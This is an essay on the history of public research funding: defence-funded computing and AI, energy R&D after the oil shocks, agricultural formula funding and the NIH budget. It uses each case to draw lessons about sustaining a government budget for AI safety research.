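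The rule was short-lived. The House voted in May 1970 to drop it for the next fiscal year, although Mansfield tried to keep it. According to Physics Today's *Confusion Mounts Over Section 203* (1970), the Pentagon meanwhile went further than the law required and stopped some projects funded with money from earlier years.

Gross, Sampat and Zhang (2026) found in *Retreating from Science* that defence funding for universities fell by nearly two-thirds by the mid-1970s and never fully recovered. Universities employed fewer scientists, trained fewer PhDs and produced less research. Early-career scientists who had defence grants in 1970 were more likely than their peers to leave, often for industry. Some of them then patented more, but innovation that drew on science appears to have fallen overall in the affected technologies. The long-run decline included defence patents, so the military also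 lost by withdrawing its funding.

Sources disagree about how much the amendment was to blame for the cuts. Gross and colleagues attribute them to political pressure in general. The National Research Council also points to the cost of the Vietnam War, which left less of the Pentagon's budget for research. *Resurgent Militarism in Academia*, in the activist magazine Science for the People, gives more weight to scientists and students who campaigned against military work on campus. Some programme managers expected to satisfy the new rule by rewriting their project descriptions, and often they probably could.

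NSF did not make up the difference either. Its computing office raised spending on basic research from $4.1 million in 1971 to $9 million in 1973, but it lost its education programmes over the same period, and the office's total budget halved to $10 million between 1972 and 1973. Mansfield had wanted civilian agencies to matter more to universities, but Congress could stop military funding without requiring anyone else to replace it.

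ARPA's computing office kept growing, but by the early 1970s more than half of its budget went to what the Pentagon calls exploratory development, which accounted for most of the office's growth after 1971. George Heilmeier, who came from industry and ran the agency from 1975 to 1977, pressed researchers for useful applications. The decline in basic research was not visible in the office's total budget. Some of the applied work, including ARPANET, was excellent.

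### The Lighthill report

Britain's best-known cut to AI funding came through a civilian body, the Science Research Council, which funded university science. The council asked the applied mathematician Sir James Lighthill to assess the field. In his 1973 report, he approved of automating practical tasks and of using computers to study the brain. He was scathing about work meant to connect the two, particularly on general-purpose robots, and thought it had delivered little of what its promoters had promised. Methods that solved small puzzles failed on real problems because the number of possibilities grew too fast.

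The council then withdrew much of its support. Histories usually give no figure for the cut, and Wikipedia's *AI winter* calls it a "large decrease". The historian Jon Agar has traced the verdict to Lighthill's career-long belief that the best research is closely tied to practical problems. If so, a different reviewer might have looked at the same laboratories and advised the council to keep funding them. Britain returned to the field on a large scale in 1983, with the Alvey programme, because it feared Japanese competition.

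A defence budget did not guarantee support for AI research. Wikipedia lists cuts by DARPA to academic AI in 1973–74, so the lack of a military patron like ARPA may not fully explain why British AI suffered. The size of the American setback is disputed. *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, argues that the AI community grew steadily through the 1970s. Both accounts can be true, since a field can gain members while its largest funder cuts funding to some of its laboratories.

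### The Strategic Computing Initiative

Fear of Japan, whose government had announced a "Fifth Generation" computer programme, led to the next big increase in American AI funding. In 1983, DARPA presented Congress with a plan to spend $600 million on chips, faster computers and AI. Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, and Robert Cooper, the agency's director, argued that national security required a strong domestic computer industry. DARPA's programme had a budget of $145 million for 1986.

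The plan included a timetable for breakthroughs. DARPA wanted to run AI programs a thousand times faster and to build three demonstrations: a vehicle that could cross hostile ground by itself, an assistant that obeyed a fighter pilot's spoken commands, and a system to advise naval commanders. Nearly half the money went to companies. Some researchers disliked the weapons, and others thought the demonstrations committed them to overly specific promises. The National Research Council reports that some AI researchers called the 1980s "years of distraction".

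DARPA wound the programme down itself. Jack Schwartz, a mathematician who took over the computing office in 1987, thought AI had promised far more than it could deliver and cut its funding sharply. The agency soon gave up on the vehicle. In *Strategic Computing*, Roland and Shiman (2002) date the effort from 1983 to 1993, by which time it had cost about $1 billion. It funded several new designs for computers with many processors, which often worked well but sold badly.

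Federal computing research kept growing while AI lost its central place in it. In 1991 Congress passed the High Performance Computing Act, which set up a five-year programme that came to involve ten agencies and covered weather forecasting, aircraft design and other scientific problems.

### SEMATECH

A programme can also end because it has done most of its job. In 1987, 14 American chipmakers that were losing business to Japan formed SEMATECH, a joint venture to improve chip manufacturing. They put in substantial money, and Congress agreed to match it with $100 million a year for five years, paid through DARPA on the grounds that the military needed a domestic chip industry. SEMATECH first planned to develop manufacturing processes itself, but soon turned to helping American suppliers of chipmaking equipment.

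Those suppliers' share of the world market had fallen from 75% to 40% during the 1980s, but by 1992 it was back up to 53%. The proportion of usable chips from American production lines rose from 60% in 1987 to 84% in 1992. DARPA kept paying after the five years were up, but in 1995 SEMATECH announced that it would give up public money. It wanted to choose its own research, work with foreign companies and stop worrying about the federal budget.

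Public money deserves only part of the credit. As the National Research Council notes, demand was also shifting from memory chips, where Japan was strong, to microprocessors, where American firms led. Nobody knows how the suppliers would have done without SEMATECH, or SEMATECH without the subsidy. The economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow estimated in 1996 that membership led firms to cut their own research and development by about $300 million. They took this as a sign that members were sharing research they would otherwise have duplicated. If so, the firms had a good reason to join without a subsidy, and some of the public money may have replaced private money.

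SEMATECH could do without government funding because its members profited from the results. Research with more widely spread benefits has no obvious group of firms to take over its funding, so a fixed end date for government support would be much more dangerous for it.

### How the defence rationale shaped the research

Defence budgets supported computing while it had few commercial customers, but they did not protect every field equally. Electrical engineering got more than 75% of its federal research money from the Pentagon, and its federal funding fell from $1.1 billion in 1972 to under $800 million in 1995, in 1995 dollars. Computer science depended less on the Pentagon, and its federal funding grew fivefold after inflation between 1976 and 1995. That funding kept growing after the Cold War, when defence budgets shrank. Having NSF as a second large funder probably helped.

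Funding for basic research in computer science rose from $65 million to $265 million, while funding for applied research rose from $116 million to almost $700 million, so the basic share fell from 36% to about 28%. Some of this shift is normal for a maturing field, but the demand for military relevance also contributed. A government that recasts AI safety as security, as Britain has done, may protect the budget but lose some of the research that has no obvious security use.

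Technology's Stories describes the promises researchers made during AI's first two booms as rarely kept but essential to its funding. Promises were easier to hold against researchers when they came with a deadline or a standard for comparison. Licklider proposed a new way of using computers but set no date for it, so reviewers could not fault him for being late. Machine translation had to compete with human translators from the start, and Strategic Computing had a published timetable. When results were late, officials who wanted to cut the funding could quote the researchers' own targets.

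## Energy research: a budget that rose and fell with the oil price

In October 1973, Arab oil producers stopped shipping oil to the United States, and by early 1974 the world price had roughly quadrupled. Congress responded by paying for research on new sources of energy. Dooley (2008) reports in *U.S. Federal Investments in Energy R&D* that federal spending on energy research, in 2005 dollars, tripled from $2.45 billion in 1974 to $7.47 billion in 1980, then fell 58% to $3.15 billion by 1988.

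### The rise and the fall in constant dollars

Before the embargo, most federal energy research was on nuclear power. The Office of Coal Research spent about $6 million a year in the 1960s and had fewer than two dozen employees. After the embargo, spending on renewable energy rose from $32 million in 1974 to $1.36 billion in 1979. The breeder reactor, designed to make more nuclear fuel than it uses, received $1.69 billion in 1977. By Dooley's count, 24% of federal energy research spending between 1961 and 2008 came in the seven years from 1974 to 1980.

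The fall looks steeper in the Congressional Research Service's *Renewable Energy R&D Funding History* (2018), which covers energy technologies but not basic science. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises industrialised countries, has also added up its members' budgets, and Oil & Gas Journal's *IEA says governments should restore energy spending* (2006) gives the totals.

| Series | 1974 | Peak | Later level | Fall from peak |
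|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, with basic science (2005 dollars) | $2.45 billion | $7.47 billion (1980) | $3.15 billion (1988) | 58% |
| US, technologies only (2016 dollars) | – | $8.6 billion (1979) | $2.0 billion (late 1990s) | 77% |
| IEA members | $5.9 billion | $15 billion (1980) | $10 billion (1987) | 33% |

Basic science accounts for much of the difference between the two American series. Its share of the energy research budget rose from about 20% to nearly 40% during the 1980s. By Dooley's totals, spending on basic science therefore held steady at about $1.3 billion a year between 1981 and 1988, while the rest of the budget fell by almost two-thirds.

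Companies did not make up the difference. Daniel Kammen and Gregory Nemet's *Reversing the Incredible Shrinking Energy R&D Budget* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2005) found that public research, private research and patenting in energy had all declined since the early 1980s. American companies halved their energy research between 1991 and 2003. Their *US energy research and development* (2007) argued for a five- to ten-fold increase in investment. The parallel decline counts against Kealey's view that private money fills the gap when governments withdraw, although cheap oil may have discouraged both public and private spending.

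### Downs's issue-attention cycle

The economist Anthony Downs described a similar pattern in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), a year before the embargo. He argued that public alarm about a domestic problem usually runs through five stages, and that the alarm is a poor indicator of whether the problem is getting better or worse.

In the pre-problem stage, conditions are bad and specialists are worried, but the public is not. Energy fits this description well. In the spring of 1973, three science writers were already complaining that nobody had paid attention to energy while it was cheap. They cited the blackout of 1965, which affected 25 million people, and a heating-oil shortage in 1972.

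In the next stage, alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm, a dramatic event frightens people, who also believe the country can solve the problem if it tries. According to the National Research Council's *Energy Research at DOE* (2001), the first government reports proposing an energy research programme appeared within weeks of the embargo. President Nixon promised that the country would need no foreign oil by 1980.

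People then realise how much money a solution would take and how much they would have to change their own lives. Interest gradually declines, because some people are discouraged, others would rather not think about the threat, and most are bored. By then, the public is usually becoming alarmed about another issue. In the final, post-problem stage, the original problem gets little public attention apart from occasional revivals. But the agencies founded during the period of enthusiasm still exist, so more effort goes into the problem than before the cycle began.

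The energy budget ended up roughly where Downs would have expected. The Department of Energy (DOE), founded in 1977, outlasted the alarm, and the 1988 research budget was still 29% above that of 1974. Funding revived briefly in 2009, when a stimulus act gave energy technologies a one-year increase of $13 billion in 2016 dollars.

The timing fits less well, because the budget kept rising for six years after the embargo. A second oil shock in 1979, after the Iranian revolution, probably renewed the alarm. Hogwood (1985) found that, across several policy areas, the activity of federal organisations peaked at the same time as public concern or just after it. A budget peak in 1979 or 1980 is consistent with that.

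Energy is still a poor test of Downs's main claim. He thought people lose interest even when the problem remains, but oil became cheaper. He also had in mind problems that hurt a minority, and fuel shortages hurt nearly everyone. He let the stages vary in length, so his theory would have fitted almost as well if the budget had peaked five years earlier or later.

### Why Congress cut the budget

Congress made the sharpest single-year cut to energy research for fiscal year 1982, when oil was still expensive. The price drifted down from 1981 but did not collapse until 1986, so cheaper oil does not explain the timing of the cuts well.

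Other importing countries faced the same oil price but cut research spending much less. The IEA total fell by $5 billion between 1980 and 1987, and American spending fell by about $4.3 billion between 1980 and 1988, so most of the drop was American. This comparison is rough because the two series may use different definitions and price years. Higher oil prices did not always lead to more research funding either. The IPCC (2007), the United Nations' climate science panel, saw no sign that governments were responding to the price rises of the 2000s as they had in the 1970s.

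The new administration's view of government explains the timing better. In February 1981, Ronald Reagan's energy secretary, James Edwards, told the Senate that federal involvement might be needed only where markets were unlikely to produce a technology in reasonable time. In 1983, DOE's advisory board recommended cutting more than half of the department's technology programmes and protecting basic science. The actual cuts followed the same pattern, but they had begun slightly earlier. Spending fell by 11% in fiscal year 1981, and Congress had settled most of that year's budget before Reagan took office.

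For applied research, the board's main test was whether companies would pay a substantial share of the cost. This is a sensible way to find out whether a company expects to sell a product, but research whose benefits no company can collect would fail the test for the same reason that it needs public money. A government that applied the test to AI safety research would keep funding the work developers already want and stop funding the rest.

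Costly failures also gave people who wanted to cut the budget good arguments. *A New Strategy to Spur Energy Innovation*, in Issues in Science and Technology, lists several large plants that DOE backed without success, including the Clinch River breeder reactor and projects to turn coal into liquid fuel. It blames the failures partly on over-optimistic engineering estimates. The breeder programme as a whole cost nearly $16 billion. *The Technology Pork Barrel*, a 1991 book on these projects, concluded that they almost inevitably became "technological turkeys" (cited in Hart 2017, *Across the "Second Valley of Death"*).

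The best-known failure was the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, which Congress created in 1980 to support commercial plants with loan and price guarantees. Its target was the equivalent of 500,000 barrels of oil a day by 1987. It backed only a handful of projects, and Congress voted to close it in 1985. The corporation was never part of DOE's research budget, and it failed after the main cuts, so it can't have caused them. Its failure may have made it harder to argue for restoring the money.

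Haste had also shaped the research. After the embargo, Congress's Office of Technology Assessment urged energy officials to demonstrate technology that already existed. The office thought solar cells were a misplaced priority and preferred solar water heaters, which were ready to install. Solar cells are now among the cheapest sources of electricity.

The oil shocks probably explain why the budget rose, and Reagan's election mostly explains why it fell so fast. Cheap oil matters more for why the budget stayed low afterwards, because after 1986 few voters had a reason to ask for it to be restored.

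### Was the research worth it?

When Congress set DOE's research budget for fiscal year 2000, a House subcommittee asked for a study of what the department's work on energy efficiency and fossil fuels had achieved since 1978. A National Research Council committee examined 17 efficiency programmes and 22 fossil-fuel programmes. It estimated economic benefits of about $30 billion from the first group and nearly $11 billion from the second, in 1999 dollars. It valued the reduction in pollution separately, at $60 billion to $90 billion.

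A few projects produced most of the economic benefit. International Information Programs' *Energy Efficiency and Fossil Energy Technologies Prove Wise Investment* (2001), a notice of the study's release, puts the total benefit at $40 billion from an investment of $13 billion. Three efficiency programmes produced nearly three-quarters of that benefit and cost about $11 million, less than a thousandth of the investment. They included better compressors for refrigerators and more efficient parts for fluorescent lights. The other 36 programmes together returned a little over $10 billion, less than they cost unless cleaner air, greater security and technologies held in reserve are also counted. Much of the cleaner air came from a single programme to reduce nitrogen oxides.

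The committee chose the efficiency programmes by judgement rather than at random, and they accounted for only about a fifth of efficiency research spending. But it compared their $30 billion of benefits with the roughly $7 billion spent on all efficiency research, so the total would have been well above the cost even if every programme it left out had been worthless. A more serious weakness is that the committee usually couldn't separate DOE's contribution from industry's. Government efficiency standards also pushed builders and manufacturers to adopt some of the new technology.

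Fossil-fuel research did worst in the years after the oil shocks. Programmes from 1978 to 1986 cost $6.0 billion and returned $3.4 billion, while those from 1986 to 2000 cost $4.5 billion and returned $7.4 billion. Part of the early loss was bad luck, since plants for making oil from coal would have been worth far more if oil had stayed expensive. But officials also put most of the early money into a few such technologies and built large plants before they knew whether the methods could compete.

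The three big successes cost so little that a much smaller budget could have paid for them. Nobody could have picked them in advance, which supports Jones and Summers's view that funders are poor at predicting success. Officials might have done better at choosing kinds of projects than individual ones. The construction industry has many small firms with little reason to do research, so it was a promising place for public money, as Arrow's argument would suggest.

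### ARPA-E

The Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E) has survived repeated attempts to abolish it. Congress created it in 2007, on the model of DARPA, to fund risky energy technologies. The Department of Energy did not want it at first. The Global Energy Institute's *Significantly Increase Research, Development, Demonstration, and Deployment of Advanced Clean Energy Technologies* criticised the department for requesting no money for it and preferring to do such work within its existing programmes. ARPA-E made its first grants in 2009 with money from the stimulus act.

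President Trump proposed abolishing ARPA-E in all four budget requests of his first term. ITIF's *Trump Budget Shortchanges Energy Innovation* (2019) describes the third attempt, when the agency's budget was $366 million. Each time, Congress refused and increased the agency's budget from the year before.

| Fiscal year | President's request | What Congress did |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Abolish | $353 million, up from $306 million |
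| 2019 | Abolish | $366 million |
| 2020 | Abolish | $425 million |
| 2021 | Abolish | $427 million |
| 2026 | $200 million | $350 million, down from $460 million |
| 2027 | $200 million | $300 million in the House committee's bill |

The requests for 2026 and 2027 would have kept ARPA-E open on less than half of its 2025 budget, and this time Congress accepted part of the cut. The House subcommittee's bill set the 2026 figure at $350 million in July 2025, according to Hill Heat's *Markup of FY26 Energy and Water Development and Related Agencies Bill* (2025), and that amount became law in January 2026. This was a 24% cut in a year when Congress, according to ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*, mostly preserved research funding. The House committee's figure for 2027, reported in the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water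 Development* (2026, updated in June), would put the agency 35% below its 2025 level before inflation if enacted.

Republicans held both houses when Congress rescued ARPA-E in 2018 and when it cut the agency in 2026, so party control does not explain the change. One difference is that Senator Lamar Alexander, a Tennessee Republican who ran the Senate's energy spending subcommittee and championed ARPA-E, retired in 2021. The form of the request may also matter, because a legislator who opposes abolishing an agency can vote to keep it, whereas a proposal to halve its budget makes a compromise on a smaller cut more likely.

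The agency may also survive but fund different research. ASME's *President's FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of Energy* describes a plan to shift ARPA-E towards AI, fusion fuels and critical minerals, and away from cutting emissions. Researchers working on emissions could then lose their funding even if Congress restored the whole budget.

### What the case predicts

If energy is a guide, a government that raises a research budget after a crisis will keep raising it for several years, then cut most of the increase within a decade of the peak. American energy research lost 86% of the funding it had gained since 1974. Large applied projects are likely to be cut first, basic research will probably last longer, and a new institution may well remain after the extra money is gone.

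The rival explanations imply that a safety budget would be cut at different times. If funding depends on fear, a budget raised after the AI incidents of 2026 should decline after a few quiet years. If it depends on who governs, the cut could come straight after an election, even if the danger had not diminished. A conspicuous failure could bring the cut sooner. Officials would also have no measure of the danger comparable to the oil price, and might mistake a quiet period for a solved problem.

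One budget in one country is weak evidence for a general rule, and Europe may be a partial exception. Its public spending on energy research has returned to about 0.08% of GDP, close to the records of the 1980s, according to the IEA's *Energy innovation enters security-focused phase as batteries dominate patent landscape*. But that recovery followed the energy crisis after Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, so it doesn't show that a budget can last without a crisis. Better evidence against the prediction would be a research budget that kept its value after inflation for ten years after the last serious incident, through at least one change of government, with no military customer or organised industry to defend it.

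## Agriculture and medicine: two budgets with organised supporters

Farmers, universities and patients' groups lobby the US Congress to fund agricultural and medical research, organised support that energy research mostly lacked once oil was cheap. The agricultural and medical research budgets have still lost purchasing power for long periods, mainly because Congress and the states did not raise them as fast as research costs rose.

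### Formula funding for farm research

In 1862, Congress began giving federal land to the states to pay for colleges that would teach agriculture and engineering. Every state now has at least one of these land-grant universities (Croft, 2022, *The U.S. Land-Grant University System*). The Hatch Act of 1887 added money for research at their agricultural experiment stations.

Benson (2022), in *Agricultural Research*, reports that since 1955 Congress has divided the Hatch money by a formula based on each state's farm and rural population. The state must match every federal dollar with a non-federal one and spend a quarter of the Hatch money on research involving several states. Each university chooses its own projects, whereas in a competitive programme federal officials and outside reviewers choose among proposals.

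Every state gets a share, so every senator has a station to defend. Stations can also count on the money when they plan plant breeding or field trials that take many years, while applicants for competitive grants can't be sure of funding. The main competitive programme for farm research could provide only 19% of the money that applicants requested in 2022 and 2023, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Public Agricultural Research Is Drifting Away From Farm Productivity*. The institute, a think tank that wants more farm research, cites one of the few comparisons of the two methods, which found that formula funding raised farm productivity more than competitive grants did. The drawback of the formula is that a state with a large rural population may not have the best research ideas.

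The well-known formula governs only a small share of public money for farm research. In 2019, the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) gave outside institutions nearly $1.1 billion for research through its main grants agency. According to *Investment in U.S. Public Agricultural Research and Development Has Fallen* (Nelson and Fuglie, 2022), only 26% of this was formula money. Competitive grants made up 38%, and Congress directed the remaining 36% to particular institutions or programmes. Formula money was less than 6% of the $5.16 billion that the country spent on public farm research. The formula also sets only each state's share of that money, and Congress decides the total each year.

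### High returns and a falling budget

Alston, Andersen and colleagues (2011), in *The Economic Returns to U.S. Public Agricultural Research*, used new state-level data to estimate the returns to farm research. On average, a state gained $21 for each dollar of research, or $32 when benefits to other states were included. About a third of the gain therefore went to states that had not paid for the research, which is Olson's problem of national borders on a smaller scale.

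Alston and colleagues also found that research takes longer to pay off than many earlier studies had assumed. Their ratios correspond to returns of only 9 and 10% a year after inflation. The ratios and the annual returns are compatible because the gains build up over decades. A dollar that earns 10% a year for 50 years becomes $117, which is worth about $27 today at a discount rate of 3%, but only $4 at the 7% that Fieldhouse and Mertens used. So the ratios do not show that farm research did better than the other federal research that Fieldhouse and Mertens studied, which returned $7.43 per dollar. A 9% return would still be a good investment for most governments if it were safe.

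Public spending on farm research still fell, from $7.64 billion in 2002 to $5.16 billion in 2019, according to Nelson and Fuglie. Both figures are in 2019 dollars, and the later one is roughly the level of 1970. They adjusted for inflation with the Biomedical Research and Development Price Index, which the National Institutes of Health (NIH) developed to track researchers' pay and the cost of equipment and buildings. SAN's *The hidden cost of dwindling agricultural research* reports an American Enterprise Institute study that found spending in 2023 was 32% below the peak.

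Much of this loss probably happened without a large cut, because budgets rose more slowly than research prices. If those prices rose by 3% a year, they went up 65% between 2002 and 2019, and a real fall of a third would mean that cash spending grew by about 12%. Agricultural Policy Review's *World Spending on Agricultural Research and Development*, by economists at Iowa State University, calls USDA's tone alarmist and cites figures in which American spending rose by about $1 billion before inflation. Both accounts can be right, because spending can rise in cash and still fall after inflation. Adjusting for consumer prices instead of research prices would also show a smaller fall, because researchers' pay has generally risen faster than the price of ordinary goods.

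Dan Blaustein-Rejto of the Breakthrough Institute told SAN that the states seem to account for the largest part of the decline. Many states used to provide more than the one-to-one match that the law requires, and they can cut this extra money without losing any federal funds.

### Why the returns did not protect the money

A legislator who cuts farm research is unlikely to be in office when the damage appears. A new crop variety can take a decade to develop, and farmers then need time to adopt it. USDA Economic Research Service's *Agricultural Research and Productivity* describes projections in which cuts do more harm in the long run than at first, and productivity growth takes time to resume after funding is restored. DTN's *An Urban's Rural View* (2026) reports that the economists Philip Pardey and Vincent Smith argue the damage has already begun, because productivity growth on American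 farms has slowed. The slowdown fits their account, but weather and disease also affect farm output.

Farmers may not gain the most from research. Suppose they sell 100 tonnes of a crop at $100 a tonne, and better seed raises the harvest by 10%. People don't eat much more when food gets cheaper, so the price might have to fall by 20% before they buy the extra ten tonnes. Farmers would then sell 110 tonnes at $80 and take in $8,800 instead of $10,000. Shoppers gain from the lower price, but few of them know that research caused it. The first farmers to plant the new seed may do well, because their harvest grows before the price drops. Exports also help farmers, since foreign buyers can take some of the larger harvest.

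This may be why the farm lobby supports research without making it a priority. Goren and Blaustein-Rejto write in *Agricultural Research Needs a Farmer-First Focus* that farm groups have put more immediate needs first and worry that research money goes to pet projects. Farmers are well organised, but the shoppers who gain most from cheaper food are one of Olson's forgotten groups.

Producers do more to support research when they can keep the gains. Government scientists in Montana began studying cattle genetics in the 1920s, and breeders later used their methods to raise the quality of Angus beef. The breeders' association created a certified brand, which, according to an estimate it commissioned, earned producers an extra $182 million in 2021. A threat can also lead producers to support research. Citrus greening, a bacterial disease, helped reduce Florida's orange harvest from nearly 250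 million boxes in 1999 to 12 million in 2025. Growers in California saw this and backed a programme of research, quarantine and tree removal.

The USDA Economic Research Service's *U.S. Agricultural R&D in an Era of Falling Public Funding* reports that private spending on food and farm research rose by 64% after inflation between 2008 and 2013, while public spending fell by about 20%. The public share of this research dropped from around half to less than 30%. That made it easier to argue that companies should pay, which Benson lists as one of the positions in the debate.

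Companies do not do the same research, however. Most food-industry research goes into new products and processing, according to the USDA Economic Research Service's *Agricultural and Food Research and Development Expenditures in the United States*. A seed company can sell a new variety, but it can't charge every farmer who learns a better way to rotate crops. A government could make the same mistake with AI safety research by counting everything developers spend on safety, including tests of their own products, as a replacement for public work.

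The experiment stations may also have weakened their own support. The share of USDA research funding that went to raising farm output fell from 64.6% in 1976 to 53.3% in 2018, as more went to subjects such as food safety and the environment. Research on those subjects may be just as valuable and could attract other supporters, but it gives farmers less reason to lobby. When the White House proposed ending Hatch funding in its 2027 budget, it complained of "pet projects" on transgender people and environmental justice.

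Supporters of farm research have been much better at resisting proposed cuts than at keeping funding in line with inflation. The administration proposed reducing federal farm research funding from $2.89 billion in 2025 to $2.45 billion in 2026, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Federal budget authority for Agriculture (350) R&D and R&D plant*. Congress largely ignored its requests for cuts, SAN reports. For 2027, House Republicans have advanced a bill that would mostly preserve the Hatch programme, worth over $250 million a year. But the Breakthrough Institute notes that Congress has not raised Hatch funding in line with inflation.

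### The doubling of the NIH budget

Medical research had greater success. Between fiscal years 1998 and 2003, Congress doubled NIH's budget from just under $14 billion to about $27 billion. Supporters had recruited leading scientists and placed articles in newspapers around the country, using messages they had tested in opinion polls. The increases began under President Clinton and ended under President Bush. Because biomedical research also became more expensive, the budget's purchasing power rose by closer to 70% than 100%.

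Congress then almost stopped raising the NIH budget. By the biomedical price index, NIH lost about 22% of its purchasing power between 2003 and 2013, the year automatic cuts hit most federal agencies. That is about 2.4% a year, nearly the same rate at which farm research funding lost value between 2002 and 2019.

Richard Freeman and John Van Reenen studied the episode when Congress was considering a similar doubling for physics, engineering and related fields. In *What if Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (2009), they report that the rapid rise and sudden slowdown caused substantial problems in the market for researchers. The doubling also failed to fix older problems that put young people off scientific careers.

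A budget that merely stops growing can cause this because research grants last several years. For example, an agency that spends 100 a year on four-year grants, each costing 1 a year, has 100 grants running, and each year 25 end and 25 begin. If its budget then grows by about 15% a year, it will reach 200 in the fifth year.

| Year | Budget | New grants |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 25 |
| 1 | 115 | 40 |
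| 2 | 132 | 42 |
| 3 | 152 | 45 |
| 4 | 175 | 48 |
| 5 | 200 | 65 |
| 6 | 200 | 42 |

In the sixth year, the agency has enough money for 200 grants, but 158 are still running, so it can start only 42 new ones. That is 35% fewer than the year before, although nobody has cut its budget. If the cost of each grant also rises by 3%, it can start only about 36.

Meanwhile, more people were applying. Universities had built laboratories and hired researchers whose salaries depended on winning grants. The success rate for NIH research project applications fell from around 30% in 2003 to about 20% in 2006. Scientists looking for a first grant lacked the other grants or permanent posts that established scientists could often fall back on. Fieldhouse and Mertens found that extra money took seven or eight years to produce extra doctorates. This delay made the problem worse, since many of the scientists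 whom the doubling attracted would have finished their training after the growth had ended.

Freeman and Van Reenen recommended giving more of the money to younger researchers. A grant pays for new knowledge and also trains the researcher, and younger researchers have more years to use that training. According to SSTI, which summarised the paper for people who work on regional technology policy, they concluded that steady long-term increases in funding do considerably more for competitiveness than rapid ones.

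The doubling was not a waste, though. Azoulay and colleagues found that extra NIH money led to more private patents, and even in 2013 NIH's purchasing power was roughly 30% higher than in 1998. *Be Careful What You Wish For*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that the doubling did not seem to produce a large surge of high-quality research, but that is difficult to judge without knowing what scientists would have done on a smaller budget. Supporters who had insisted on gradual growth might have ended up with less, because Congress may not have stayed interested long enough.

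Funding for medical research also recovered, unlike funding for farm research. Congress raised NIH's budget every year from 2016 to 2023, to more than $47 billion. If research prices have risen by 3% a year since 2003, NIH would need about $53 billion in 2026 to buy what it could at its 2003 peak. Its budget of about $47.5 billion is about 11% short of that.

### Disease groups and the division of the money

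Patients' groups lobby for research on particular diseases as well as for NIH as a whole. Hegde and Sampat (2015), in *Can Private Money Buy Public Science?*, tested whether this lobbying changes what NIH funds. They studied 955 rare diseases between 1998 and 2008, according to a press release from NYU Stern, the business school where Hegde teaches. They estimated NIH's spending on each disease by searching its grants for keywords, and compared the results with NIH's own figures for 33 of the diseases. They then examined whether lobbying was associated with support in Congress, and whether that support was associated with more research money.

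Diseases whose supporters lobbied tended to receive more "soft earmarks", in which Congress urges NIH to study a disease without legally requiring it to. Hegde and Sampat found that these earmarks were associated with more funding only in special grant programmes that let NIH target particular diseases, not in grants awarded through ordinary peer review. The effect therefore seems limited to a part of the budget where officials had discretion.

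Lobbying may also have given Congress and NIH useful information. Groups lobbied more for diseases that caused more suffering, and lobbying was more likely to coincide with a change in funding where the scientific prospects were good. This evidence is correlational, however, and a promising discovery could lead patients to lobby and NIH to spend more even if the lobbying had no effect.

People with a rare disease are the kind of small group that Olson expected to organise. AI safety research has no patients, and the most likely equivalent would be people whom an AI system has already harmed. They would have more reason to lobby for research on harms like theirs than on dangers that haven't hurt anyone yet.

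### Money approved and grants awarded

In 2025, the Trump administration asked Congress to cut NIH's 2026 budget by 41%, or about $19.6 billion, and to reduce its 27 institutes to eight. Congress refused both, and the president signed the appropriation in February 2026. Published totals range from $47.2 billion to $49 billion, so NIH's supporters defeated the cut whichever figure is used.

NIH then awarded the money late. WXXI News' *Under Trump, NIH funding disruptions have evolved. Here's what the numbers show* (2026) reports that NIH ran about 44 days behind its usual pace in committing funds in fiscal year 2025, and 42 days behind through early July 2026. A government shutdown in the autumn of 2025 caused some of the second delay. NIH had also lost thousands of staff. Jennifer Troyer, who oversaw grants at NIH's genome institute until the end of 2025, said an extra review stage let the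 health department or the White House stop awards she had already signed. According to HealthDay's *Drop in NIH Funding Delays Thousands of Studies* (2026), NIH also used software to search proposals for terms such as "racism" and "vaccination refusal".

Mid-year grant counts were misleading about the full year. By 6 March 2026, NIH had awarded 1,189 new and competitively renewed grants, compared with 2,322 a year earlier, according to Fierce Biotech's *Despite boosted funding, NIH still slow to award grants*. But NIH passed the previous year's count by the end of May and finished the fiscal year only 2% below the 2024 total. The figures below are from AAMC's *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026). AAMC represents medical schools, which depend on these grants, but it used public records.

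| NIH grants to outside researchers | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All grants | 64,000 | 58,500 | 56,600 |
| New and competitively renewed grants | about 16,000 | about 13,000 | 15,680 |
| Money for competitive research projects paid in full at the start | $964 million | $2.1 billion | $1.9 billion |

NIH committed its whole grants budget in both 2024 and 2026, yet it made 12% fewer grants in 2026. One reason is that it paid for more projects in full upfront instead of year by year. A four-year project paid for upfront takes as much from the first year's budget as four similar projects paid for annually. The Scientist's *Facing the New Reality of NIH Funding* reports that the White House budget office wants NIH to pay for most new grants upfront. For 2026, Congress limited upfront payments to the amount NIH had spent on them in 2025.

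The 12% fall probably overstates how much research stopped. NIH does not have to renew a grant it has already paid in full, so a running project may drop out of the annual count. Full payment also protects a project from later cuts and frees money in later years, but fewer applicants can win a grant during the changeover. NIH made about 3,000 fewer competitive awards in 2025, which hurt the applicants who would otherwise have received them, even if some won funding a year later.

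Delaying grants does harm even when all the money eventually arrives. Joshua Gordon, a former director of NIH's mental health institute, told the New York Times that people lose their jobs because laboratories don't know whether a grant will come through. A laboratory that lets a trained researcher go in April cannot simply resume the experiment in September. This loss would not show up in NIH's appropriation or its year-end spending.

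### What organised support achieved

In both fields, supporters could defeat cuts that were proposed openly. A proposed 41% cut to NIH or an end to Hatch funding gives universities in every state a clear reason to call their representatives. Inflation shrinks budgets without a proposal for supporters to oppose, and it has done more lasting damage to farm research than any single president's budget request.

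Supporters of medical research eventually won back much of the funding lost to inflation, but supporters of farm research did not. A likely reason is that patients and their families want the results for themselves, while farmers have reason to doubt that they will benefit. University hospitals and medical schools also depend directly on NIH grants. Farm groups want other things from the same congressional committees, such as crop insurance and subsidies.

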